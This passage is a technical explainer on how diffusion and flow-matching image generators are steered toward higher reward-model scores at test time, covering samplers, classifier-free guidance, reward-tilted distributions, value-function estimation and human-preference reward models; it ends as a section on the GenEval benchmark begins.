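# Steering diffusion models toward higher reward at test time

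## How a diffusion model makes an image, and where a reward can enter

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion, its larger successor SDXL and FLUX use this method or a close variant. The user types a prompt, and a neural network trained on captioned pictures turns noise into an image meant to fit it. Often the image doesn't match the prompt well, because an object is missing or the wrong object has a requested colour. One remedy is to train the network further. Another is to leave the network's weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged and use more computation during generation, with a reward model guiding the result toward higher scores. A reward model is a function that takes an image and its prompt and returns a score representing human preference or prompt fidelity. Researchers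 call this use of extra computation test-time scaling, or inference-time scaling. Where the reward can enter depends on what the model does at each step.

### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Training starts from the reverse of generation. Take a clean image x_0, which to a computer is a long list of numbers, and add Gaussian noise (independent random draws from a bell curve) of strength σ_t:

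x_t = x_0 + σ_t × noise

The index t runs from 0, where σ_t is zero and the image is clean, to T, where σ_t is so large that practically nothing of the image survives. Adding noise in this way is called the forward process, and it involves no learning. Many models also scale down the image's values as they add noise, which changes the formulas but little else.

The network is trained to undo this by predicting x_0 from x_t and the noise level, with a penalty on the squared error. Many clean images could have produced the same x_t, so the prediction that minimises the expected squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each image is given x_t. This average, called the denoised estimate, is close to a finished image at low noise and blurry at high noise. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) shows that at high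 noise it approaches the mean of the whole training set.

The denoised estimate also supplies the quantity on which the theory rests. At each noise level, some noisy images are more probable than others. The score is the gradient of the logarithm of that probability density: the direction in which a small change to x_t raises its probability fastest. (The word has nothing to do with the score a reward model gives.) Tweedie's formula, which Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, derive in several ways, connects the two:

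denoised estimate = x_t + σ_t² × score

A network that can denoise therefore knows the score as well, after a subtraction and a division.

In a toy example from Karras and colleagues, the training set holds just two "images", the numbers −1 and +1, equally common. The denoised estimate is then tanh(x/σ²). If the noisy value is 0.5 and σ = 2, the estimate is 0.12, because under that much noise the value could almost as easily have come from −1 as from +1, and the score points back toward the middle. With σ = 0.5, the estimate is 0.96 and the score points toward +1. The estimate of 0.12 resembles neither training image, which is a problem for any method that judges a half-finished image by its denoised estimate.

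### From noise to picture

Running the process backward takes surprisingly little. As *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) set out, once the forward process is fixed, the reverse process depends on the data only through the score. A sampler, the procedure that turns noise into an image, draws pure noise at the highest level and then follows the score down. In the simplest version, a step from noise level σ to a lower level σ′ is a weighted average:

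new x = (σ′/σ) × current x + (1 − σ′/σ) × denoised estimate

A step from σ = 10 to σ = 8, for instance, keeps 80 percent of the current noisy image and mixes in 20 percent of the estimate. The network then makes a new estimate from the slightly cleaner image, and the sampler repeats the step. Jumping straight to σ′ = 0 would return the blurry first estimate.

As the steps get smaller, this procedure approaches the solution of an ordinary differential equation, or ODE. Only the starting noise is random, so it determines the image. In the toy case, every positive starting value ends at +1 and every negative one at −1.

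A stochastic sampler instead follows a stochastic differential equation (SDE). At each step it removes more noise than the schedule requires and adds some fresh noise back. One starting noise can therefore lead to many images, and in the toy case a path that begins on the positive side can still cross to the negative side while the noise is large. Lai and colleagues explain that, with an exact score, both samplers produce the same distribution of images at every noise level, though they can turn the same starting noise into different images.

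With a learned score, stochastic and deterministic samplers also differ in image quality. Karras and colleagues argue that fresh noise helps correct errors from earlier steps, but they also found that too much gradually washes out detail. Any added noise made results worse for their improved model of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, but some still helped on the more varied ImageNet pictures. The practical difference for steering is that a stochastic sampler can continue a half-finished image in different ways, while a deterministic one always continues it the same way.

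Flow-matching models such as FLUX learn a velocity, the direction and speed at which a noisy image should move, and normally sample by solving an ODE that follows it. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) note in *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* that flow matching and diffusion are mathematically equivalent, then apply their steering method to FLUX.

### Prompts, guidance and latent space

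To obey a prompt, the network takes the text as a further input, and its score becomes the score of images given that text. On its own this tends to follow the prompt too loosely. The usual fix is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced for models that take a class label ("malamute") in place of a sentence. During training they blank out the label at random for a fraction of the examples, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without it. During sampling they run the network twice at each step and extrapolate from one answer past the other:

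guided prediction = (1 + w) × prediction with prompt − w × prediction without prompt

At w = 0, this is the plain conditional model. Larger values push the image away from what the network would draw without a prompt. Lai and colleagues write the same rule with a single weight equal to 1 + w, so "guidance scale" means different things in different papers.

Stronger guidance reduces the variety of the images. Ho and Salimans raised w from 0.1 to 4 on 64×64 ImageNet images. The Inception score, which is higher when a classifier can label the images easily, rose from 66 to 260. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower, rose from 1.55 to 26.2. Individual images became clearer examples of their class, but the collection as a whole became less like the real images. Classifier-free guidance is thus already a kind of steering,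 but it favours images that the model itself associates strongly with the prompt, whether or not a person would agree.

Most commercial text-to-image models denoise in a latent space, a compressed representation of images, and then use a separate network called the decoder to turn the finished latent into pixels. The formulas above still apply, with x standing for the latent. However, if the reward model takes pixels as input, the latent must be decoded before it can be scored.

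### One prompt, two starting noises

Kim and colleagues use the prompt "a photo of a yellow bird and a black motorcycle" to compare sampling methods. In an idealised run with this prompt, the sampler starts by drawing a latent of random numbers. In the first steps, the denoised estimate is a blur, roughly the average of everything the model associates with the prompt. As the noise falls, large regions settle, such as a background, a dark mass and a small bright patch beside it. Fine details such as feathers and spokes appear last. Lai and colleagues describe this coarse-to-fine order as characteristic of diffusion models.

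Suppose one starting noise happens to lead to two separate regions, one dark and one bright. The dark region becomes a motorcycle, the bright one becomes a bird, and the image matches the prompt. A different starting noise leads to a single mass in the centre, which becomes a motorcycle with a yellow fuel tank, and there is no bird. Once the layout has settled, the remaining steps only sharpen what is already there, so they don't add the bird.

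Experiments on object counts and positions support the idea that the starting noise carries a layout. In *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, Li, Le and colleagues (2024) varied the seed, the number from which a computer generates the starting noise, in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They averaged the network's attention maps, which show where it places the named object, and found that each seed favoured its own areas of the image across different objects and backgrounds. On prompts for two objects, one seed gave 14 correct images out of 16 and another gave 3.

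They picked that pair to illustrate the contrast, so a larger test is a better guide. It used five seeds, with 480 images per seed and prompts asking for four objects. The best seed was right 41.0 percent of the time and the worst 28.3 percent, a difference that would very rarely occur by chance. On object categories outside that test, the best seed scored 38.3 percent and the worst 17.5 percent.

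Some seeds are slightly better than others. Sampling only from the three best seeds for each count raised Stable Diffusion 2.1's accuracy on prompts for two to six objects from 37.5 to 43.0 percent, but accuracy for exactly two objects fell from 75.0 to 73.3 percent. Choosing seeds by their average performance is a weak substitute for using a reward model to score the image that a given seed produces for a given prompt.

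### Counting the cost, and why more steps stop helping

Papers in this field usually measure compute in function evaluations, or passes through the diffusion network, and abbreviate the count as NFE. This count can differ from the number of steps. The sampler that Karras and colleagues recommend evaluates the network twice at every step except the last, so 256 steps take 511 evaluations. Classifier-free guidance also doubles the number of passes. Ho and Salimans therefore acknowledged that the fair comparison was between their sampler at 128 steps and a rival's at about 256, and at that setting theirs had the worse Fréchet distance. NFE also leaves out the decoder, the reward model and any gradient computation, so it understates the compute that steering uses.

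The obvious way to use more evaluations is to take more denoising steps. This helps at first because shorter steps follow the true path more closely. Each step moves in a straight line toward the current denoised estimate, while the true path bends as the estimate changes. Once the steps are short enough to follow the bend well, halving them again changes almost nothing.

Adding steps leaves two problems unsolved. First, the network's score is an approximation, so the image will still be slightly off however many steps the sampler takes. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) attributes the diminishing returns to the accumulation of these approximation errors and the errors from taking finitely many steps. Second, and more important for prompts like the one above, a deterministic sampler with more steps converges on the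 image determined by its starting noise, so the unlucky noise still produces the yellow motorcycle, just computed more accurately. A stochastic sampler might avoid this, but only by chance, because it doesn't compare the result with what the user asked for.

### Where the reward can act

Extra computation therefore has to go into choosing between alternatives, and the simplest thing to choose is the starting noise. Ma and colleagues treat generation as a fixed mapping from noise to image and search over its inputs. They either generate several images, score them and keep the best, or look for better noise near a noise that scored well. The reward model scores only finished images, as it was designed to do, and the sampler needs no changes. However, each candidate requires a full generation, even if its layout was already beyond recovery at an early step.

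Choosing between partial images avoids some of that waste. A sampler can carry several partly denoised images at once, dropping the poor ones and copying the promising ones, or it can try several continuations of one image and keep the best. Both methods need to score unfinished images. They commonly do this by decoding the model's estimate of the denoised image and scoring the result, which is blurry in the early steps.

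They also need randomness during sampling. *Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search* (2025) points out that a flow model's ODE gives each partial image only one possible continuation, so two copies of a promising one would finish as the same picture. That paper and *Inference-Time Scaling for Flow Models via Stochastic Generation and Rollover Budget Forcing* (2025) both replace the ODE with an SDE that adds fresh noise at each step but keeps the same distribution at each noise level.

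A reward can also change the sampling path. The sampler follows the score at every step, and one can add a second term that points toward higher reward. The standard method computes how the reward of the denoised estimate would change if x_t changed slightly, by working backward through the reward model, the decoder and the diffusion network. This takes a lot of time and memory, and it rules out any reward without a usable gradient, such as a person's verdict. Kim and colleagues avoid the backward pass by first making a batch of preview images that take little compute, scoring them, and steering the sampler toward the high-scoring ones.

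Finally, training can use the reward to change the model's weights before any user types a prompt. Lai and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One is reinforcement learning against a reward model, with a penalty for straying from the original network. The other trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected images, and needs no separate reward model. The training happens once and doesn't slow generation afterwards. The trained model still starts from noise and follows a score, so the other three interventions remain available.

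## What it means to sample toward higher reward

Searching over noise, selecting among partial images and following a reward gradient all require deciding which images should become more likely, and by how much. Most work on steering aims for a distribution of images that balances the reward against the diffusion model's original distribution, instead of simply looking for the one image with the highest reward. A reward model only approximates human judgement, so its highest-scoring image may be one that the diffusion model would almost never produce and that nobody would like.

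### The reward-tilted distribution

Let p(x) be the probability that the unsteered model produces the finished image x for a given prompt, and r(x) the reward of that image. The reward-tilted distribution is

p*(x) = p(x) × exp(λ × r(x)) / Z

The steering strength λ sets how much the reward counts. Z is the average of exp(λ × r(x)) over the unsteered model's images, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Kim and colleagues target this distribution, as do Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*.

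Suppose that a model can produce only three images for some prompt, and that the best one is rare:

| Image | Reward | Base probability | Tilted, λ = 1 | Tilted, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.0006 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.97 |

At λ = 1, image C has a weight of 0.05 × e², or 0.37. The three weights add up to Z = 1.75, so C's probability is 0.21. The average reward rises from 0.35 to 0.81. At λ = 5 it reaches 1.97, but nearly every sample is C. As λ grows without limit, the distribution collapses onto the image with the highest reward. This limit is plain reward maximisation, where the base probabilities only exclude images that the model can't produce.

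The ratio between two images shows what λ does:

p*(C) / p*(B) = p(C) / p(B) × exp(λ × (r(C) − r(B)))

Only differences in reward matter, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as multiplying λ by 10, so a value of λ means little without the scale of the reward. Kim and colleagues set λ to 5000 in most of their experiments with ImageReward, a reward model trained on human preferences, where average scores ranged from about −0.1 to 1.5. At λ = 5000, a reward 0.01 higher multiplies an image's odds relative to another image by e⁵⁰, so the stated target is almost pure maximisation. Kim and colleagues report that their images remain varied, presumably because their approximate sampler doesn't reach that target.

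### Reward minus a penalty

The exponential form follows from a simple trade-off. Suppose we can choose any distribution q over images, and we want a high average reward without moving far from p. A common measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p), which is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The goal is then to maximise

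average reward under q − (1/λ) × KL(q‖p)

Multiplying by λ doesn't change which q is best, and it turns the goal into the average under q of

λ × r(x) − log(q(x)/p(x))

The definition of p* implies that λ × r(x) = log(p*(x)/p(x)) + log Z. Substituting this makes p(x) cancel, and the goal becomes

log Z − KL(q‖p*)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The second reaches its minimum of zero only when q = p*, so the reward-tilted distribution is the unique solution.

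The three-image example confirms this at λ = 1. Always producing C gives a reward of 2 but a penalty of 3.00, for a total of −1.00. Leaving the model alone gives 0.35. The tilted distribution gives 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56, which is log Z. Some papers put the weight on the penalty instead. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses α for our 1/λ, so a small α means strong steering.

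Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) point out in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* that measuring distance by KL is a choice, and compare it with a Wasserstein penalty, which grows with how far each sample has to move. In their example, the base distribution has two equal clusters, centred on −2 and +2, and the reward is highest at +2. Tilting, which results from the KL penalty, mostly changes how often each cluster appears, so the cluster at −2 falls from 50 percent of the samples to about 11 percent. With the Wasserstein penalty, a sample at −2 moves to 0, a value that the base model rarely produces. For images, tilting resembles picking good pictures more often, while the Wasserstein approach resembles editing each picture. Picking is safer for keeping images realistic, but it can't produce a picture that the model never makes.

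### The score of the tilted distribution

A sampler works on noisy images, so it needs the score of the tilted distribution at every noise level. Imagine drawing finished images from p* and adding noise to them with the usual forward process. The density of a noisy image x_t is then a sum over all the finished images x_0 it could have come from. Leaving out the constant Z:

p*_t(x_t) ∝ sum over x_0 of p(x_0) × p(x_t | x_0) × exp(λ × r(x_0))

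By Bayes' rule, p(x_0) × p(x_t | x_0) equals p_t(x_t) × p(x_0 | x_t). The factor p_t(x_t) is the same for every x_0, so it comes out of the sum:

p*_t(x_t) ∝ p_t(x_t) × E[exp(λ × r(x_0)) | x_t]

Here E[… | x_t] is the average over the finished images that x_t could become, weighted by their probability. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives

tilted score = model's score + gradient of log E[exp(λ × r(x_0)) | x_t]

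Kim and colleagues call the logarithm in the last term the expected future reward, and Madhow and colleagues call it the soft value function. At the end of denoising, it equals λ × r(x_0). At the start, it is close to log Z for every x_t, because pure noise carries almost no information about the image.

In the toy model with two "images", a noisy value of 0.5 at σ = 2 gives a denoised estimate of 0.12, which corresponds to a probability of 0.56 for +1. If +1 has a reward of 1, −1 has a reward of 0, and λ = 2, tilting multiplies the weight of +1 by e². This raises its probability to 0.90 and the denoised estimate to 0.81. The sampler then takes its ordinary step toward 0.81 instead of 0.12.

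### Why the extra term is hard to compute

The network predicts the average of x_0 given x_t, but the expected future reward depends on the full distribution of finished images, and a few rare images with high rewards can dominate it. A sampler that follows the tilted score also needs the gradient of this expectation at every step.

How hard this is depends on the reward. In *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) assume that the model's scores are exact and ask which rewards allow efficient sampling. If the reward is linear in x, then λ × r(x) has a constant gradient b. In the notation used here, the steered denoised estimate then exactly equals the network's ordinary estimate at the shifted input x_t + σ_t² × b. The toy reward is the straight line (1 + x)/2 and λ = 2, so b = 1. The shifted input is 0.5 + 4 = 4.5, where the network's estimate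 is tanh(4.5/4) = 0.81, the same value as before.

A slightly more complicated reward can make the problem intractable. Moitra and colleagues consider a base distribution of random lists of −1s and +1s, which is easy to denoise. The reward penalises the square of the sum of the entries, weighted by a given list of whole numbers. If those numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, the tilted distribution puts at least 200/201 of its probability on such splits. Sampling from it therefore solves an NP-hard problem, so no efficient sampler can handle every case unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP, which most researchers doubt. This makes a general-purpose exact method very unlikely, so practical methods have to approximate. However, the result concerns a worst case with enormous penalties, and it doesn't show that ordinary image rewards are as difficult.

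### Three ways to estimate it

The most direct estimate comes from full rollouts. From the current x_t, a stochastic sampler completes the image n times, the reward model scores the results, and the estimate is the logarithm of the average of exp(λ × reward). This takes a lot of computation because the sampler has to repeat it at every step. With 50 steps and 8 rollouts before each, the rollouts take 8 × (50 + 49 + … + 1) = 10,200 function evaluations, compared with 50 for an ordinary image. Recent methods shorten each rollout but still need new ones at every step. Kim and colleagues avoid new rollouts by rewriting the average so that every step can use the same batch of preview samples.

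Using only a few rollouts can also be misleading. Suppose x_t could become the images A, B and C with the base probabilities above, and λ = 5. The true expected future reward is log Z = 7.04, almost all of it due to C. Eight rollouts miss C about 66 percent of the time, in which case the estimate is at most 5.

A much cheaper estimate skips the rollouts and scores the denoised estimate:

expected future reward ≈ λ × r(denoised estimate)

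This approximation takes one pass each through the diffusion network, the decoder and the reward model. Gradient guidance relies on it, as do the usual forms of sequential Monte Carlo, which use the estimated values to decide which partial images to copy. Some error comes from the blur of early image estimates, and some arises because the reward of an average generally differs from the log-average of exponentiated rewards. Kim and colleagues find that the error grows with λ.

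The remaining option is to learn the expected future reward. Madhow and colleagues generate many complete runs from the unsteered model, record the intermediate states and final rewards, and fit a function that predicts the expected future reward from x_t. Fitting happens before any user types a prompt, and the diffusion model's weights stay fixed. However, the learned function is specific to one reward model and one value of λ. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) describes a compromise used by some fine-tuning methods, which keep the easily computed estimate and train a small network to predict its error.

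Madhow and colleagues also bound the harm from an imperfect value function. If λ × r always lies between −B and B, the total variation distance between the resulting distribution and the true target (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of images) is at most e^(2B)/2 times the combined error of the learned function across all steps. For rewards between −1 and 1 and λ = 5, that multiplier is about 11,000, so the bound is useful only if the combined error is below about one in ten thousand. The actual distance may be much smaller than the bound, but the bound guarantees little when steering is strong.

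### How far off the denoised estimate can be

A Gaussian example makes the error of the cheap estimate exact. Suppose the finished value x_0, given x_t, has a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and the reward is r(x) = −(x − a)²/2, which is highest at a. Averaging exp(λ × r) over that distribution gives

expected future reward = −λ(m − a)² / (2(1 + λv)) − ½ log(1 + λv)

The cheap estimate puts m into the reward:

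naive estimate = −λ(m − a)² / 2

When the model's images follow a normal distribution, v depends on the noise level but not on x_t. The last term of the exact formula then has no gradient, and the exact push toward a is the naive push divided by 1 + λv. With λ = 10 and v = 0.5, the naive push is six times too strong. If m = 0 and a = 1, exact guidance moves the denoised estimate from 0 to 0.83. Naive guidance moves it to 5, far past the highest-reward value of 1.

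Naive guidance fails here because it ignores the spread of possible outcomes. When many outcomes are still possible, some already lie near a, and tilting only has to give them more weight. Naive guidance instead treats m as the finished image and pushes it toward a. As the noise falls, v shrinks and so does the error. The naive push is 1.5 times too strong at v = 0.05 and 1.05 times too strong at v = 0.005. The errors are therefore largest early in sampling, when the layout is still forming.

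Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, track this error over a whole generation. (They omit the ½ in the reward, so their factor is 1 + 2λv.) For a base distribution with variance 1 and, in the notation above, λ = 4, the mean of the true tilted distribution is 80 percent of the way from the base mean to a, and its variance is 0.2. Naive guidance moves the mean 128 percent of the way, past a, and reduces the variance to 0.018. Using a smaller constant λ doesn't recover the right distribution. If the base distribution is a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, dividing λ by the correct factor at each noise level recovers it with no extra computation. For real images the variance is unknown, so they treat it as a setting to tune.

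They also show that a few rollouts do little to help. In this Gaussian case, the gradient from a single rollout equals the naive one on average, because the logarithm cancels the exponential when there is only one term. More rollouts correct the excess slowly, because the change in the final samples grows no faster than the square root of log k, where k is the number of rollouts.

The problem depends on the shape of the reward as well as on λ. *Steepest Guidance* (2026) proves that, for a Gaussian with a linear reward, the rollout gradient is exact with any number of rollouts. The naive gradient is also exact in this case, because the spread adds only a constant to the expected future reward. The toy model with two images has a linear reward but isn't Gaussian, and naive guidance moves its denoised estimate to 1.11, beyond both images.

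A method can raise the reward by pushing too hard, so a higher score is no evidence that it samples the tilted distribution more accurately. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) compares exact tilting with "greedy" guidance, which follows the reward gradient of the image the sampler is currently heading toward. In the Gaussian case, the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/λ under tilting but exponentially under greedy guidance. Greedy guidance also gets a higher average reward than the exact target.

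Guidance can also be too weak. Dandapanthula and Boffi consider two equally likely, well-separated clusters, where every image in the left cluster has a penalty of R and every image in the right cluster has none. Under the tilted distribution, an image falls in the right cluster with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λR)), or 95 percent when λR = 3. Guidance that differentiates through any finite number of rollouts reaches it half the time, the same as the unsteered model. Each rollout's gradient is zero because a small change to x_t alters the odds of reaching the right cluster but not the reward within either cluster. A reward for whether the yellow bird is present is also mostly flat among images with the bird and among images without it. Generating n images and keeping the best finds the right cluster with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, or 94 percent with four images.

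### Soft best-of-N and classifier-free guidance

Selecting among finished images can also produce the tilted distribution. Ordinary best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring of N images. A soft version picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × reward). As N grows, the distribution of the chosen image approaches p*. This needs no gradient and no estimate for noisy images, but N may have to be large. In the three-image example, soft best-of-N can't return C more often than C appears among the candidates. With four candidates, C appears 19 percent of the time, but the target at λ = 5 is 97 percent, which takes at least 67 candidates to reach.

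Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, use this limit to relate best-of-N to classifier-free guidance. The usual account of guidance is that it aims at the distribution

p(x | c) × p(c | x)^w, rescaled to add up to 1

where c is the prompt or class label, w is the guidance weight, and p(c | x) is the probability of c given the image. This is a reward-tilted distribution, with log p(c | x) as the reward and w as the steering strength. Jiao and colleagues draw N images from p(x | c) and pick one with probability proportional to p(c | x)^w. As N goes to infinity, the result converges to the distribution that guidance is meant to produce.

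The assumptions are strong. The candidates must come from the true conditional distribution without guidance, p(c | x) must be available, and the two methods must use the same exponent. Jiao and colleagues suggest estimating p(c | x) from how much better the network denoises the image with the prompt than without it, which takes more function evaluations. They give no rate of convergence for diffusion models. Their proof for language models assumes rewards between 0 and r_max and requires N to be at least roughly exp(2λ × r_max). With r_max = 2 and λ = 5, nearly 500 million candidates are sufficient, though this is probably far more than necessary.

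The result also describes only the intended distribution of classifier-free guidance, which guidance doesn't produce in practice. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) cites Bradley and Nakkiran, who show that stochastic and deterministic samplers with guidance produce different distributions, neither of which is the intended one. The cause resembles the error in the low-compute reward estimate. Relative to the model without a prompt, the exact term is the logarithm of the average of p(c | x_0)^(1+w) over possible finished images. Guidance instead averages p(c | x_0) first and multiplies the logarithm of that average by 1 + w. *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025) identifies the missing correction as a force that pushes samples apart, which fits the loss of variety that Ho and Salimans measured.

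That paper also shows that the guided network's output isn't a valid denoised estimate for any distribution of images. This affects reward steering because researchers usually add the reward on top of classifier-free guidance. Kim and colleagues, for example, use a guidance scale of 7.5 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The formula for the tilted score assumes that the model's score belongs to a real noised distribution, so in those experiments it would hold only approximately even if the expected future reward were known exactly. Soft best-of-N doesn't need that assumption because it reweights whatever finished images the sampler produces.

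## How image quality and human preference are measured

The theory of steering assumes that the reward r(x) is given. In practice, the reward usually comes from a neural network that predicts which of two images people would choose, or from a program that checks whether an image contains what the prompt describes. Researchers also use these scores to report how well their steering worked, so a result means little to readers who don't know what the score measures and how often it matches people's judgments.

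### Learning a score from people's choices

A preference model learns from comparisons. Annotators look at two images made for the same prompt and choose one. The network gives each image a score, and the usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

P(image 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the annotator's choice. If image 1 scores one point higher than image 2, the predicted probability that the annotator chose image 1 is 73 percent. The loss is then 0.31 if the annotator chose image 1 and 1.31 if the annotator chose image 2.

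This loss depends only on differences between images for the same prompt, so a higher score on one prompt than on another is weak evidence of a better image. Comparing two methods on the same prompts avoids this problem.

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied this loss to 136,892 pairs of images generated from 8,878 real user prompts. Annotators rated each image for fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the four to nine images for each prompt. On 6,399 held-out comparisons, the model agreed with people 65.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance and 65.3 percent agreement between two annotators.

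For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected choices through a web app where people who wanted images for themselves typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The researchers used 583,747 of these choices to fine-tune CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text, and called the result PickScore. On 500 held-out examples, PickScore matched the user's choice 70.5 percent of the time, compared with 68.0 percent for human experts and 56.8 percent for random guessing, which earns partial credit for ties. Kirstain and colleagues describe this as superhuman, but the experts were friends and colleagues who didn't know what the user had in mind, and with 500 examples each figure has a standard error of about 2 points.

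*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduces HPS v2, which is also a fine-tuned CLIP but is trained on a wider range of images. The 798,090 human choices in its dataset cover images from nine generators as well as real photographs. The researchers used ChatGPT to remove style words from the prompts, because about 15 percent of the prompts in their source named the artist Greg Rutkowski. HPS v2 scores fall in a narrow range, so a steering strength that suits ImageReward won't suit HPS v2. On animation prompts, for example, Stable Diffusion 1.4 averages 27.26 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 averages 27.48.

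The successor, *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), uses 1.17 million comparisons that include images from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev. It replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images). To allow for inconsistent annotation, the network outputs a mean and a spread for each score, and the predicted probability averages over both. Predicting a spread added only 0.6 points of accuracy on the paper's own test set, while Qwen2-VL was 13.4 points more accurate than CLIP under the same training conditions.

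They compared the main scores on four sets of human choices. The numbers are the percentage of pairs in which the score favoured the image that people preferred:

| Score | HPD v3 test set | HPD v2 test set | Pick-a-Pic test set | ImageReward test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| HPS v2 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
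| Aesthetic predictor | 59.9 | 76.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| CLIP | 48.6 | 65.1 | 60.8 | 57.1 |

HPSv3 predicts the human choice 85 percent of the time on HPD v2 (the dataset behind HPS v2) but only 67 percent of the time on ImageReward's test set. This is probably partly because HPD v2 pairs images from different generators, which often differ greatly in quality. Wu and colleagues found that annotators agreed 93 percent of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the much weaker GLIDE, but only 65 percent of the time when comparing it with Stable Diffusion 1.4. ImageReward's test images all come from Stable Diffusion. Steering compares images that one model makes for one prompt, so the 67 percent figure is the better guide to HPSv3's accuracy in that setting.

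A score with that accuracy can still be useful for selection, because the best and worst of many images differ more than two typical images do. Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 100 prompts, varying the noise and the wording. Human raters preferred PickScore's top choice to a random image generated from the original wording 71.4 percent of the time. Averaging over many images also makes a score more reliable. When Ma, Shui and colleagues ranked 11 generators by average score, the rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.94 for HPSv3, 0.87 for HPS v2, 0.81 for PickScore and 0.77 for ImageReward.

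### Matching the caption and looking good

CLIPScore needs no preference data. CLIP converts an image and a text into two lists of numbers, and its training on 400 million image–caption pairs makes matching pairs point in similar directions. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, defined the score as

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine similarity, 0)

CLIPScore measures how well an image matches a caption by taking the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings and multiplying it by 2.5. The factor only stretches the usual range of about 0 to 0.4 to about 0 to 1. The score was designed to judge captions of existing photographs. When one noun in a true caption was swapped for a wrong one, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle", the true caption scored higher 87.2 percent of the time. The score doesn't directly measure whether an image is attractive or free of distortion, and its rank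 correlation with human judgments across 11 image generators was only 0.30. Later papers often use larger CLIP models, so their values aren't directly comparable.

The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, so a beautiful motorcycle gets the same score whether the user asked for a motorcycle or a bird. LAION, an organisation that publishes open image datasets, fitted a linear model to CLIP's image features using three datasets, including one of 250,000 photographs that people had rated from 1 to 10. More complicated models had slightly lower prediction errors, but LAION chose the linear one because its top-ranked images looked best to the team. On HPD v2, this predictor still agrees with people more often than ImageReward does, which suggests that many of their choices depended more on looks than on the prompt.

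### Scoring an image that is still noisy

These models are designed to score finished images, but resampling and stepwise search need scores much earlier. Xu and colleagues tracked the ImageReward score of the denoised estimate over 40 steps for several starting noises. All the scores were low until about step 15, and the better images began to stand out between steps 15 and 30. Good and bad images were generally distinguishable only after step 30, when a sampler has already used three quarters of its function evaluations.

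An alternative is to train a reward model on noisy latents. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, built one called DiNa-LRM from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and about 800,000 of the HPSv3 comparisons. For each pair, they add the same noise to both latents, pass them through the diffusion network, and use a small additional network to turn its internal features into a score. The predicted probability becomes less certain as the noise level σ_t rises from 0 to 1:

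P(image 1 preferred) = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(2 × (2σ_t² + 0.01)))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A score difference of 0.2 gives a probability of 92 percent for clean images, 60 percent at σ_t = 0.4 and 55 percent at σ_t = 0.8, so training does not require confident predictions about images that are mostly noise.

DiNa-LRM averaged 71.5 percent accuracy over four test sets, or 72.5 percent when it combined three noise levels. HPS v2 averaged 70.1 percent and HPSv3 74.8 percent. Even on finished images, DiNa-LRM worked best after Liu and colleagues added a moderate amount of noise. It also skips the decoder, and in a fine-tuning test it needed 71 percent less computation for the reward than HPSv3 and roughly halved peak memory.

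DiNa-LRM is tied to the latent space of one family of generators, and it may miss flaws visible only in pixels. Its accuracy also falls at high noise levels, where early selection would save the most computation. It learns only to predict a choice between two images, so its output is not the expected future reward.

### Checking the prompt object by object

A preference score combines prompt fidelity and appearance in one number. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) instead tests whether an image contains what the prompt specifies. Its 553 prompts cover six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, colour, position, and two objects with different colours. "A photo of a yellow bird and a black motorcycle" fits the template for the last task.

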